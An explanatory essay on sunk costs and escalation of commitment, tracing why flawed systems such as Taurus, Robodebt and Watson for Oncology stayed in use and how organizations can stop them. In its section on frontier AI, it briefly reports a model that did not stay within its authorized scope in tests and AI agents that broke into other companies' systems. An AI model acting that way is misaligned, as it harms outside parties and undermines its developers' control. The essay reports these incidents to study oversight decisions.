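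In Arkes and Blumer's best-known scenario, students imagined they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin, then found that both were on the same weekend. They expected to enjoy Wisconsin more and could not return either ticket, yet 33 of 61 chose Michigan. In a later version, people had won the choice of either trip in a radio contest, and 44 of 86 chose the $100 trip. This casts doubt on the sunk-cost explanation of the original result, because the winners had spent nothing. Some people may have assumed that a trip costing twice as much must be better, despite what they were told.

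Taking an economics course did not make students less prone to the sunk-cost error. Arkes and Blumer had an economics professor give the original ski question to a class that had covered sunk costs that semester, and about a third of the students chose Michigan. The share was about the same among psychology students, whether or not they had studied economics.

#### Why the money might matter

Arkes and Blumer think people continue because stopping would mean admitting they had wasted money. In one scenario, a person has cooked two identical TV dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, and can eat only one. Most students didn't care which, but 21 preferred the $5 dinner and only 2 preferred the $3 one. The choice has no effect on what happens next, so throwing away the more expensive dinner must just feel more wasteful. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* tested three studies from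 later work by Arkes on the same idea and replicated two of them.

Arkes and Blumer's other explanation comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses. According to the theory, each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose the pain of a loss equals the square root of its size in millions of dollars. A manager who is down $400 million feels 20 units of pain. She is offered an even bet to win or lose another $100 million. If she wins, the pain falls to √300, or 17.3. If she loses, it rises to √500, or 22.4. The average is 19.8, slightly below 20, so she takes the bet. She would refuse the same bet if she had lost nothing yet, because people dislike losing $100 million more than they enjoy winning it.

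Under this explanation, the manager in the example takes the bet because she measures its outcomes from the company's position before it spent the money. If she measures them from the company's current position instead, she turns the bet down, and the sunk cost no longer affects her decision. A decision-maker who was not there when the company spent the money might find it easier to start from the current position.

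### How large the effect is, and where it fails to appear

*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) pooled about 100 samples from research done between 1976 and 2013. On average, sunk costs moved people towards the option they had already invested in by half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. This means roughly 69% of people with a large sunk cost lean more towards continuing than the average person with little or none.

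Roth and colleagues distinguish two kinds of choice that earlier researchers had lumped together. In a utilization decision, someone has paid in full and decides whether to use the thing, as with the theatre tickets. In a progress decision, someone has started a project and has to spend more to finish it, as with the aircraft. The average sunk-cost effect was 0.58 standard deviations for utilization decisions and 0.44 for progress decisions, which is not a significant difference. The effect weakened over the months for utilization decisions, but for progress decisions it was strongest after a long delay.

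Releasing the $400 million model as it stands would be a utilization decision, and paying for the repair would be a progress decision. If companies behave like the participants in these studies, money already spent should, over time, have less influence on decisions about a finished system and more on decisions about an unfinished project. It is far from certain that they do, since most of the studies asked people, often students, about imaginary money. Older participants were less susceptible in utilization decisions, and executives are usually older than students. Roth and colleagues found no reliable benefit from familiarity with economics, although results differ between individual studies. Bank employees trained in economic decisions still favoured a holiday they had paid more for, while accountants and MBA students did better than psychology students when deciding whether to continue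 a property project.

Some experiments with real consequences found little or no sunk-cost effect. Friedman and colleagues (2007) designed a computer game in which players spent part of a limited budget to sail to islands and dig for treasure. The cost of reaching an island should not have affected how long players dug there, and for most players it didn't. In a large field experiment in Zambia, Ashraf and colleagues (2010) sold households a water purification solution at different prices. Households that paid more did not use more of it.

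The treasure hunt differs from the aircraft scenario in ways that probably matter. Players made the same kind of choice many times, so they could learn, and nobody would think less of them for leaving an island. A company decides whether to abandon a major project perhaps once every several years, with investors and journalists watching.

Staw's result has replicated less consistently than the sunk-cost effect itself. In *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm* (1986), Singer and Singer made participants responsible for a failing choice, the condition in which escalation should have been greatest, and observed none. Some types of participant cut the failing division's funds, and others split the money about equally. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), Białek and colleagues tried to replicate the result with 365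 participants, who "simply invested more in more promising projects". FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists that attempt as failed and another from 2022 as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reported partial support.

Responsibility for a past decision may still make people defend it, but the effect appears too inconsistently in role-plays to justify assuming it in any particular company. There is much stronger evidence that money already spent sways people in hypothetical choices, and the evidence may be stronger still for software. In *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects*, Wang and Keil (2007) pooled 20 experiments and found a large effect, which was stronger when the imaginary project involved information technology.

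### Other causes of escalation

Sunk cost is only one of many proposed causes of escalation of commitment. In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) reviewed more than 35 years of research on them. According to *The psychology of project termination*, which draws on their review, researchers have studied three causes far more than the rest: sunk cost, self-justification and closeness to completion.

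Staw was looking for self-justification, in which a manager who chose a project defends it because abandoning it would mean that she chose badly. Unlike sunk-cost reasoning, which could affect anyone who takes the job, self-justification should disappear when somebody else takes over. One possible remedy is therefore to let one person start a project and another decide whether to continue it. Dunegan tested this in a working organization and found conditional support.

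*Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) studied real commercial loans. Escalation of commitment decreased when the bank monitored its lending officers more closely or moved a borrower to a different officer. But some officers resisted downgrading a borrower's risk rating because a downgrade would lead the bank to intervene, and they went on to escalate their commitment to those same borrowers.

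The remedies in these two studies mostly involved changing or monitoring the decision-maker, whereas NIST proposes changing the tester. The lending officers also show how a separate department can backfire. If a poor test result automatically brings in outside reviewers, the developers who run the first tests have a reason to record good results.

Closeness to completion is harder to separate from sunk cost, because a project that has used 90% of its budget is usually about 90% finished. The aircraft scenario has this problem, since the students who said yes were finishing a plane, while those who said no would have had to start one. *The critical point*, an article for project managers, reports Conlon and Garland's 1993 argument that earlier researchers had confused the two and so exaggerated the role of sunk cost.

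Garland and Conlon (1998) studied experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students to find out whether sunk costs or closeness to completion makes people want to keep investing in a project. Closeness to completion had a strong effect, and there was no sign of the usual sunk-cost effect. Garland and Conlon think that as a project advances, finishing it replaces the goals people began with. If so, engineers who set out to build a useful product could end up wanting above all to ship it.

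Wanting to finish a project is often sensible, since the last 10% may cost little and deliver most of the benefit. It was a mistake for the airline because the finished plane would have had no buyers. For AI developers, the two causes, past spending and being close to finishing, occur together, because the late tests that find serious defects come when the company has spent the most and has the least left to do.

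A manager may also continue a project because stopping would end her career. Suppose the head of the $400 million project expects to lose her job if the company scraps the model, but thinks there is an even chance that nobody will trace any harm to the defect after release. Releasing the model is bad for the company and its users but good for her. Her reasoning is sound but the company has given her the wrong incentives, so explaining sunk costs to her would not change her decision.

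Political sponsors have similar reasons. In 1981 the US Congress debated whether to keep funding the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project that had already cost $1.1 billion. Senator Jeremiah Denton said that terminating it would be an "unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Arkes and Blumer quote this as an example of the sunk-cost effect, but concede in a footnote that the senators may have had other motives. Denton represented Alabama, where much of the waterway lies. Arkes and Blumer fairly point out that he evidently expected the argument to persuade people, whether or not it had persuaded him.

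The supersonic airliner Concorde is a similar case. The British government privately regarded the plane as a commercial disaster that it should never have started, but political and legal obstacles kept both it and the French government from pulling out. The British ministers apparently knew that the money was gone. They continued because leaving would have brought new trouble, which is a future cost. Roth and colleagues nonetheless cite Concorde as a project that continued so as not to waste the money already invested, and biologists speak of a "Concorde fallacy" in animals.

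### Software projects and managers who ignore bad news

*Cutting Your Losses*, by Mark Keil and Ramiro Montealegre (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2000), draws on an eight-year study of more than 40 software projects that continued long after they were in trouble. It also cites a survey in which auditors of information systems judged that 30% to 40% of all IT projects escalate to some degree. "To some degree" is a broad category, and nearly every software project runs late, so the figure is probably a better guide to how often auditors are dissatisfied than to how often managers keep spending on failing projects.

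California's system for tracking child support is one case. In 1992 the state gave Lockheed Martin a three-year contract worth $75.5 million. By 1995 the system was unfinished and the estimate had grown to $260 million, yet the state's technology department carried on. In January 1997 an independent firm reported that the problems would probably never be solved. The report alone did not stop the work, and a committee of the state assembly had to take up the matter before the state cancelled the project that November. By then, costs may have reached $345 million.

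The London Stock Exchange's Taurus project shows more clearly how a manager comes to disregard a warning. Taurus was meant to replace the paper records used to settle share trades. In 1986 the exchange expected it to take three years and cost £6 million. By 1988 the estimate was £60 million, and the exchange dropped the project the following March. A committee representing the brokers, banks and other interested parties then considered 17 designs and revived Taurus with a compromise among them, at £50 million.

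Peter Rawlins became chief executive in November 1989 and doubted the project from the start. He raised his concerns with the chairman and leading bankers, concluded that he could do little, and left the project alone. The exchange bought a software package that it expected to adapt in a year for £1 million. By mid-1992 the supplier had modified only half of it, at a cost of £14 million. The launch date moved from October 1991 to April 1992, then to May 1992, and then to 1993. In 1991 Rawlins again considered stopping the project but let it continue. He cancelled it in March 1993, after the exchange had spent over £80 million on it and firms in the City of London had spent an estimated £400 million.

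Self-justification is a poor explanation for Rawlins's behaviour, because he had inherited Taurus and had never believed in it. Pressure not to dissent explains it better. Keil and Montealegre quote an observer who said that nobody would oppose the project publicly because it had become "sacrosanct", although several people opposed it quietly. In a blog post about the case, *the abilene paradox of escalation* (2004), Manasclerk suggests that many projects escalate because everyone assumes that the people who matter still want them. Manasclerk also says that the executive who wanted to end Taurus kept hearing that everything was fine, and that he resigned the day after he killed it. If so, a real career risk also contributed to the delay.

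In August 1991 the exchange asked an outside accounting firm, Coopers & Lybrand, to review Taurus. The firm concluded that the project was feasible but would take until April 1993 at the earliest. But by Rawlins's own account, a full-time partner from Coopers was already overseeing the project, and in 1992 the project manager asked for 18 more of the firm's consultants. Coopers may have given its honest opinion, but its own staff were being paid to work on the project it was reviewing.

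Sunk costs may have played a part, but we can't tell from the record. By October 1991 the exchange had spent its £50 million budget and expected a final cost of £80 million to £90 million. The right question was whether a working system would be worth the remaining £30 million to £40 million, plus what the City firms still had to spend, given the chance that the system would never work. Rawlins could have put that question to the board without having to persuade anyone that the first £50 million had been a mistake.

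Denver's new airport shows that a public failure can change a manager's mind faster than private reports. In 1992 the city ordered a computerized baggage system for $175.6 million. In April 1994 it invited reporters to watch a test with 7,000 bags, and they saw clothes lying in piles under the tracks. Mayor Wellington Webb postponed the opening indefinitely, and at first he insisted that the system had to work before the airport could open. As the delays grew more expensive, he dropped that requirement and had a manual system built. The airport opened 16 months late and nearly $2 billion over budget.

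Keil and Montealegre conclude that managers have to recognize the problem, re-examine the original choice, find an alternative and carry out an exit that the people involved can accept. They admit that the first step is difficult because every large project has setbacks, and a manager who stopped at each one would never finish anything. This limits what can be learned from their cases, because they chose projects that had escalated and did not look at those whose managers ignored similar reports, pressed on and succeeded.

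### Can it be rational to honour a sunk cost?

Several economists and philosophers have defended taking past spending into account. The economists Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon argued in "Do Sunk Costs Matter?" (2010) that doing so can be rational because of information, reputation, or limits on money and time. The writer Gwern Branwen's *‘sunk cost bias’ directory* lists related work, including a paper on sunk cost as a "self-management device" and a model of software projects as options.

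The simplest of these reasons is that past spending can carry information. A new manager who inherits the $400 million model may know little about it, but her predecessors' decision to keep funding it suggests that they thought it was promising. Past effort can also bring success closer. Arkes and Blumer discuss a person who has waited a long time for a bus and wonders whether to take a taxi. If the buses run at regular intervals, each minute of waiting makes it more likely that one will come soon, so it can make sense to keep waiting.

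A company also has a reputational reason to continue a project, since investors may be less willing to fund a company that abandons its projects. If scrapping the model would cost the company $50 million in this way, even releasing the defective model, at −$30 million, looks better than scrapping it, though repair is still best. For individuals, a habit of finishing things may guard against quitting whenever work gets unpleasant.

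A project can also be worth keeping for the options it leaves open, though outsiders might think the company is refusing to give up on a failure. Suppose the company could store the model for six months at a cost of $10 million, and its researchers have an even chance of finding a way to repair the defect for $20 million instead of $80 million. If they succeed, the model nets $90 million before storage costs. If they don't, the company can still do the expensive repair and net $30 million. The average is $60 million, or $50 million after storage. Repairing the model now would net only $30 million, so waiting is better as long as the delay loses less than $20 million in revenue.

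The usual reply is that these are all future benefits and belong in the calculation, but none of them makes the $400 million already spent a reason to continue. In the example, the investors' reaction is worth $50 million, and the option to wait adds $20 million to the value of repair. There is no reason for either sum to match what the company has spent. A manager who says "we can't waste $400 million" has not made any of these arguments, even if one of them applies.

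In "The Sunk Cost 'Fallacy' Is Not a Fallacy" (2019), the philosopher Ryan Doody goes further, arguing that people can reasonably care about the story others could tell about their lives and make sacrifices so that it doesn't look like a string of misjudgements. An economist can again count this as a benefit, but if satisfying a wish about the past counts as a benefit, hardly any case of honouring sunk costs is a mistake. The argument seems reasonable for someone who finishes a dull novel, but it is much weaker for an executive, who would be spending shareholders' money and exposing users to a defect to make his own record look coherent.

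In an essay, Gwern doubts that sunk costs do individuals much harm and suggests that the convincing examples come from organizations, where the causes are probably not psychological. Concorde and Taurus partly support him. If he is right, looking for a bias in executives' thinking is often the wrong approach, and NIST's second premise, that past investment keeps flawed systems in use, can be true without anyone committing a fallacy, because the investment may have created contracts, careers and promises that are hard to abandon.

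A board that suspects sunk-cost reasoning about a $400 million model can ask its managers what they would do if the model had cost $40 million, with the same defect, repair bill and expected revenue. Managers who would scrap the cheaper model but want to release the expensive one should have to explain what future benefit the other $360 million has bought. They may have an answer, since investors could well react more sharply to a larger write-off, but they should be able to estimate how much that benefit is worth.

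## Why flawed AI systems stay in use and what ends them

Organizations seldom publish the records outsiders need to tell sunk-cost reasoning from a good reason to continue. Australia's Robodebt scheme is an exception. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used an automated system to claim back welfare payments, often from people who owed nothing. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses.

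Robodebt was rule-based automation and involved no machine learning. People wrote its central rule, which was to divide one number by another. The case is still useful because an official told that an automated system is wrong faces much the same choice whether its rules came from a programmer or from training.

### How averaging produced false debts

People on income support in Australia report their earnings each fortnight, and the law bases their payment on what they earned in that fortnight. Employers report pay to the tax office and could give one total for the whole tax year. The Department of Human Services (DHS) compared the two records and asked people to explain any difference online. If someone didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the employer's total, DHS assumed they had earned that total evenly over the period the employer had stated. The Royal Commission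 describes this procedure in the overview of its findings, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

Suppose a student works full time for the first half of the tax year, earning $2,000 a fortnight, then stops to study and draws a benefit of $600 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule, her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $150 a fortnight. Her employer reports paying her $26,000 for the year.

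| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights (working) | Last 13 fortnights (studying) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | $175 | $175 |
| Overpayment the system finds | $0 | $425 |
| True overpayment | $0 | $0 |

She has reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but the system calculates an overpayment of $425 in each of 13 fortnights, or $5,525 in total. A 10% penalty brings the debt to about $6,078. By the same arithmetic, she could have claimed $175 for every fortnight she worked, but the scheme checked only for overpayments. If her employer had given the exact dates of her job, there would have been no debt.

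Income averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Professor Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that it suits students especially badly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. He had warned about the problem in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

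For years before Robodebt, DHS had compared tax records with welfare records only to find cases to investigate. Its staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the people concerned and asked employers for details if necessary. They seldom used averaging, and often had the recipient's agreement when they did. Under Robodebt, DHS planned to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years with as little staff involvement as possible. Recipients had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although DHS's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. DHS also left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

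### Five years of warnings

DHS designed the scheme and made welfare payments, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for welfare policy and law. DSS's lawyers saw the legal problem before the scheme existed, but according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, the Royal Commission found no evidence that DSS passed their advice on to DHS at the time. DHS still heard the objection a few weeks later.

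The table below draws mainly on the Attorney-General’s Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) and the Royal Commission's overview.

| When | Warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | DSS lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | DHS kept developing the proposal |
| 2014 | DHS found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts its staff calculated by hand | DHS kept developing the proposal |
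| January 2015 | DSS told DHS that the scheme would need new legislation | DHS took the word "averaging" out of its draft brief to the minister |
| May–June 2015 | In a pilot, about 60% of people did not respond to DHS | A draft brief for the head of DHS went no further than a general manager |
| Early 2016 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her superiors that the process could not calculate debts properly | DHS launched the online system that July |
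| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the minister about false debts | The minister had some technical faults fixed but kept averaging |
| January 2017 | The acting head of DHS asked for legal advice on averaging | DHS stopped work on the request |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm advised DSS in a draft that averaging was not permissible | DSS never had the advice finalized and did not act on it |
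| March 2019 | Government solicitors told DHS that it had no legal basis for the debt in a court case | DHS recalculated that debt to zero and sought the Solicitor-General's opinion |

The pilot should have been enough to stop the launch. If 60% of people didn't respond, DHS would apply averaging in about 520,000 of the 866,857 planned reviews, and it already knew that averaging rarely matched a proper calculation. The 95% figure doesn't measure how large the differences were, so some debts may have been only slightly wrong. But the scheme was designed to avoid checking, so DHS had no way to tell which ones.

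DHS also had a misleading measure of accuracy. It announced that about 80% of its initial letters in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called this a 20% error rate. Neither figure measured accuracy, because the system automatically produced a debt for many people who never replied, including people like the student above, so the 80% included false debts. According to DHS's figures, 76% of people who had gone through the online system by late January 2017 had debts based on averaging.

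In 2017 a DSS lawyer advised that DHS could use averaging "as a last resort", but cited no legislation or case. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reports that the Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the departmental advice on averaging "about as lame as you can get". A former DHS lawyer told her that he had raised concerns in 2017.

### Why the scheme continued

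Sunk costs explain little about why the Robodebt scheme survived. The Royal Commission's overview accounts for its survival without suggesting that anyone wanted to justify what it had cost to build. The closest example is Alan Tudge, who became minister for human services in February 2016. The Royal Commission found that a large part of his motive for refining the system in early 2017 was to "save face", since he had publicly endorsed it the year before. He was justifying his own earlier position, and that motive did not depend on how much had been spent on the system.

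Fear of a growing refund bill can also look like sunk-cost reasoning, although the bill is a future payment. Every false debt that DHS collected was money it might have to repay, so admitting that averaging was unlawful became more expensive each month. When the government stopped, it repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. Continuing makes such a bill larger, but it may arrive after the manager responsible has left. There is no direct evidence that DHS officials reasoned this way, though they had a strong incentive to.

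Promised budget savings explain much more of why Robodebt stayed in use. In May 2015 the government announced a package of welfare measures that it expected to save $1.7 billion over five years, most of it through Robodebt. It later extended the scheme to more tax years, and in December 2016 it relied on further welfare savings in its plan to balance the budget. The Royal Commission concluded that stopping "was never an option" because of the focus on savings. Officials measured success by the number of reviews completed and the amount saved, according to a passage in *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, compiled by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia.

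Expected savings are a legitimate reason to continue a scheme, as long as they are real. Robodebt's included money that people didn't owe. They were also shrinking, because DHS had overestimated the number and size of the debts and had to hire large numbers of temporary staff when the online system failed. By then it was apparent that the scheme would never save what the government had promised. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* puts its cost to government agencies at $971 million, excluding the settlement of debts and compensation. The scheme therefore continued less because of the savings themselves than because ministers had promised them and would have had to retract that promise publicly.

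Career risk explains why so few people reported the problem to someone who could end it. One DHS manager testified to a fear of delivering "bad news". The Royal Commission thought this fear might be why the pilot results never reached the secretary, Kathryn Campbell, but considered it equally possible that she had heard them orally and preferred not to have them in writing. It also found that the department's chief counsel did not recommend independent legal advice because she knew senior executives didn't want it. The executives expected such advice to confirm that the scheme was unlawful, with consequences for their careers.

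Concealment explains how the scheme survived people who would have stopped it, but not why officials hid the legal problem. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way DHS assessed income would not change. Later, when welfare recipients appealed and a tribunal held that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt, DHS corrected the individual cases but did not ask DSS to consider appealing. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other recipients had little chance of learning about them. The concealment was deliberate, so it was not structural secrecy, although poor communication between the two departments probably made it easier.

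The most serious concealment involved the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government and was independent of both departments. He opened an investigation in early 2017. DSS first gave him only its new, favourable legal advice. When he pressed for earlier advice, DSS handed over the 2014 opinion but falsely said that DHS had since changed the scheme to meet the lawyers' concerns. DHS staff also contributed a good deal to his report. He concluded that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, and for the next two years ministers cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. His review prolonged the scheme because he depended on the departments he was investigating for his facts.

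Some of these findings about motive are inferences, and a later investigation reached narrower conclusions. The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which interviewed or examined more than 40 witnesses. Its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. A general manager at DHS had intentionally misled DSS officers while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and a deputy secretary at DSS had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. *Operation Myrtleford* found that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct as the law defines it. They included Campbell and the chief counsel, as well as Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to Cabinet as minister for social services. Whether they engaged in corrupt conduct is a narrower question than whether they ignored warnings, but the findings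 are a good reason to be more confident about what officials knew than about why each of them acted as they did.

Two lawsuits ended Robodebt. DHS avoided a ruling in the first by recalculating the debt to zero, but the case led it to ask the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion. He advised in September 2019 that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The government then settled the second case and in November announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone. DSS's lawyers had raised essentially the same objection five years earlier, but now a judge was about to rule on it, and the ruling would bind DHS.

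### Watson for Oncology

Commercial cases are harder to reconstruct because companies rarely face an inquiry with such powers. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments to doctors. IBM trained it with specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and sold it to hospitals in several countries.

*IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments*, a 2018 article by Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news site STAT, described internal IBM presentations from 2017 that the reporters had obtained. IBM's staff had recorded customer complaints and examples of bad recommendations. They put much of the blame on Watson's training, for which doctors had made up a small number of hypothetical patients instead of using real patients' records. A doctor at a Florida hospital had told IBM that the hospital bought the product partly for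 marketing and couldn't use it for most cases. In response to the article, IBM said it had improved the product based on feedback.

We know from these presentations that people at IBM were aware of serious faults while the company was selling the product. We don't know who decided to keep selling it or what alternatives they considered. They may have been unwilling to write off years of investment, or worried about the Watson brand, which IBM had advertised heavily. Or they may have thought they could fix the faults at a reasonable cost, in which case continuing might have been sensible, at least if IBM clearly warned hospitals. The published documents don't establish the motive, though people often cite Watson as an example of the sunk-cost fallacy.

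A hospital that buys an AI product to market itself gets some of the benefit even if its doctors ignore the recommendations, so it has less reason to cancel when the recommendations are poor.

### Studies of systems that were stopped

Two groups of researchers have collected cases in which organizations halted automated systems. In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Joanna Redden and colleagues at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab identified 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. The systems were for areas such as policing, child welfare and benefit fraud detection.

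The most common recorded reason for dropping a system was that the agency doubted its effectiveness. Criticism or protest by civil society groups, critical press investigations and legal action were also frequent, and many cases had several reasons. It is hard to say whether internal doubts or outside pressure mattered more, because an agency that is being sued has an obvious interest in saying it dropped the system because of poor performance.

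*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Nari Johnson and colleagues, 2024) analyses 40 cases in which an organization abandoned an algorithm because of actual or potential harm. It divides the process into six phases, which can repeat: discovery of a harm, diagnosis of its cause, dissemination to the public, dialogue between critics and the organization, a decision by the organization, and death, when the system is shut down or replaced.

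Robodebt got through the first three phases quickly once it was running at full scale. DHS began sending 20,000 notices a week in September 2016, and by January 2017 newspapers were reporting many false debts and explaining how averaging caused them. The decision to stop came almost three years later. Better testing would have saved little of that time, because outsiders already knew what was wrong. In the Johnson study's terms, the scheme was stuck in the dialogue phase until the courts forced a decision.

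Both studies include only systems that somebody stopped. Like the studies of groupthink that look only at failures, they have no comparison group, so they can't show how often criticism succeeds or whether lawsuits work better than press coverage. They also probably miss systems that organizations dropped before anyone outside knew about them. If internal critics often succeed at that stage, these studies will underestimate their influence.

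### Stopping at the frontier

In September 2026, OpenAI provided a rare public example of stopping a model before release. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model, the product of the first and usually most expensive stage of training, to train it further.

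A company guided by sunk-cost reasoning would probably release the model. Keeping the base model isn't a sign of such reasoning either. If the fault arose in later training, OpenAI can redo that part and avoid the future expense of repeating the first stage, as in the repair option for the $400 million model. If the fault lies in the base model itself, further training might waste money, and an unwillingness to start again could be a sunk-cost error. Outsiders don't know which stage caused the fault.

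The decision also doesn't prove that internal testers can stop a launch by themselves. OpenAI made it two months after its agents had broken into other companies' systems, and days after it had paused training of its most capable models because of another incident. Testers' findings may have more influence at such a time than usual. GPT-6.1 Astra was also easier to hold back because no customers depended on it.

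Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards for a more dangerous model. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

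Anthropic's stated reason for not pausing alone is what its rivals would do next, although the decision might look like sunk-cost reasoning. Suppose Anthropic would lose 5 units of benefit by pausing. The pause would reduce expected harm by 10 units if the other companies paused too, but by only 1 unit if they carried on, so it is worthwhile only if the others join. Past spending is not part of this calculation. The argument would be equally strong if Anthropic had spent a tenth as much, and it would no longer apply if there were no rivals, even with the same spending.

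The competitive argument against pausing alone can still be wrong. Every company in the race can use it, and if they all do, nobody pauses even though all of them would prefer a joint pause. A company may also overestimate how much safer the world is with itself near the front, especially when that belief is profitable. A policy change based on competition is not evidence of sunk-cost reasoning, though some executives may privately hate the thought of wasting their investment. Answering the competitive argument would take an agreement or a law that also binds competitors, not a lesson about sunk costs.

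Anthropic's actions later in the year fit this reading. In August it said it had paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks, so dropping the pledge did not rule out all pauses. In September Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for the industry to coordinate its pace. A company that kept going mainly because of its past investment would have little reason to ask for that.

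### Making it easier to stop

An organization can make some of these decisions before it has much to lose. NIST recommends that organizations set thresholds for deactivating an AI system, assign responsibility for deactivating it, and take it out of service when it exceeds the organization's risk tolerance. Setting a threshold before launch helps because nobody yet knows whether the system will cross it. After a bad result, people who want to continue can find a reason to discount it.

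DHS could have set such a rule for Robodebt. It had expected far more people to respond than did in the pilot, so it could have decided beforehand to stop if, say, more than 30% failed to respond. It could also have required debts calculated by averaging income to match hand-calculated ones in nine out of ten cases. Robodebt would have failed both tests before its online launch.

A withdrawal criterion needs a sample large enough to reliably distinguish acceptable error rates from unacceptable ones. Suppose the bank will withdraw its loan model if it wrongly rejects more than 5% of self-employed applicants, and validators recheck a random sample of 100 of them each month. If the true rate is an acceptable 4%, the sample will exceed the limit by chance about one month in five, and managers will soon learn to ignore the alarm. If the true rate is 8%, the sample will exceed the limit in about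 82% of months. With a sample of 1,000, false alarms fall to about one month in twenty, and the check will almost never miss a rate of 8%. The bank should do this calculation before launch, because complaints about the sample size will sound like excuses if they are made later.

Anthropic's pledge to pause was a criterion fixed in advance, but the company was free to remove it. An organization must be able to revise its criteria as circumstances change, but it can make revision harder by publishing the criteria, requiring someone outside the project to approve changes, and refusing to change a limit while testing a system against it. These measures don't help much if the same executives control every step.

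Another safeguard is to have someone who did not approve the project decide whether to continue it. The studies of bank lending mentioned earlier suggest that changing the decision-maker can reduce escalation of commitment, and Robodebt is an example. While Campbell was away in January 2017, the acting head of DHS, Barry Jackson, asked for legal advice that the department had not obtained in two years of running the scheme. The Royal Commission found that Campbell then told staff to stop work on his request because she was concerned that the Ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful.

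A newcomer isn't always enough to end a project, though, as the London Stock Exchange found with Taurus. Tudge hadn't approved Robodebt either, but he promoted it and believed the Cabinet's decision bound him. The new decision-maker therefore needs clear authority to end the project, and should use it before having to defend the project in public.

Organizations also need a plan for what happens after they stop using a system. NIST mentions backup systems, a study of the effects on whatever depends on the withdrawn system, and criteria for putting a repaired version back into use. If the bank has kept its earlier scoring method in working order, it loses some accuracy for a few months when it withdraws the loan model. If it has dismissed the staff who understood that method, it may be unable to lend at all without the model, and managers will tolerate a much worse one. OpenAI could undo the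 GPT-4o update quickly because it still had the previous version.

DHS staff could have returned to reviewing 20,000 files a year, but the department had no fallback for the savings the government had already written into the budget. A decommissioning plan for a system like Robodebt would need to include a way to cover that shortfall and a process for dealing with decisions the system had already made. People who had paid false debts needed refunds, which the government did not announce until May 2020, six months after it had stopped relying on averaging alone.

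To deal with warnings that never become official, the Royal Commission also recommended that both departments either finish draft legal advice or record their decision not to, with reasons. It thought DSS should do this within three months of receiving a draft. Under such a rule, DSS could still have ignored the August 2018 advice, but by that November a named official would have had to sign a document explaining why. According to the *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Australian Government accepted all of the recommendations, some only in principle.

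## Red-teaming a plan and red-teaming a model

People now use "red-teaming" to mean two things. Model red-teaming is testing an AI model by trying to make it behave in harmful or unwanted ways. Plan red-teaming is organized criticism of the assumptions behind a decision, such as whether to build or release a system. Testing can show how a system behaves, but someone still has to ask what the results mean for the plan. DHS, for example, launched Robodebt despite the results of its own pilot.

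NIST conflates red-teaming a plan with red-teaming a model, since it recommends adversarial testing of systems to protect against groupthink, which is a fault in how people make decisions.

### From war games to chatbots

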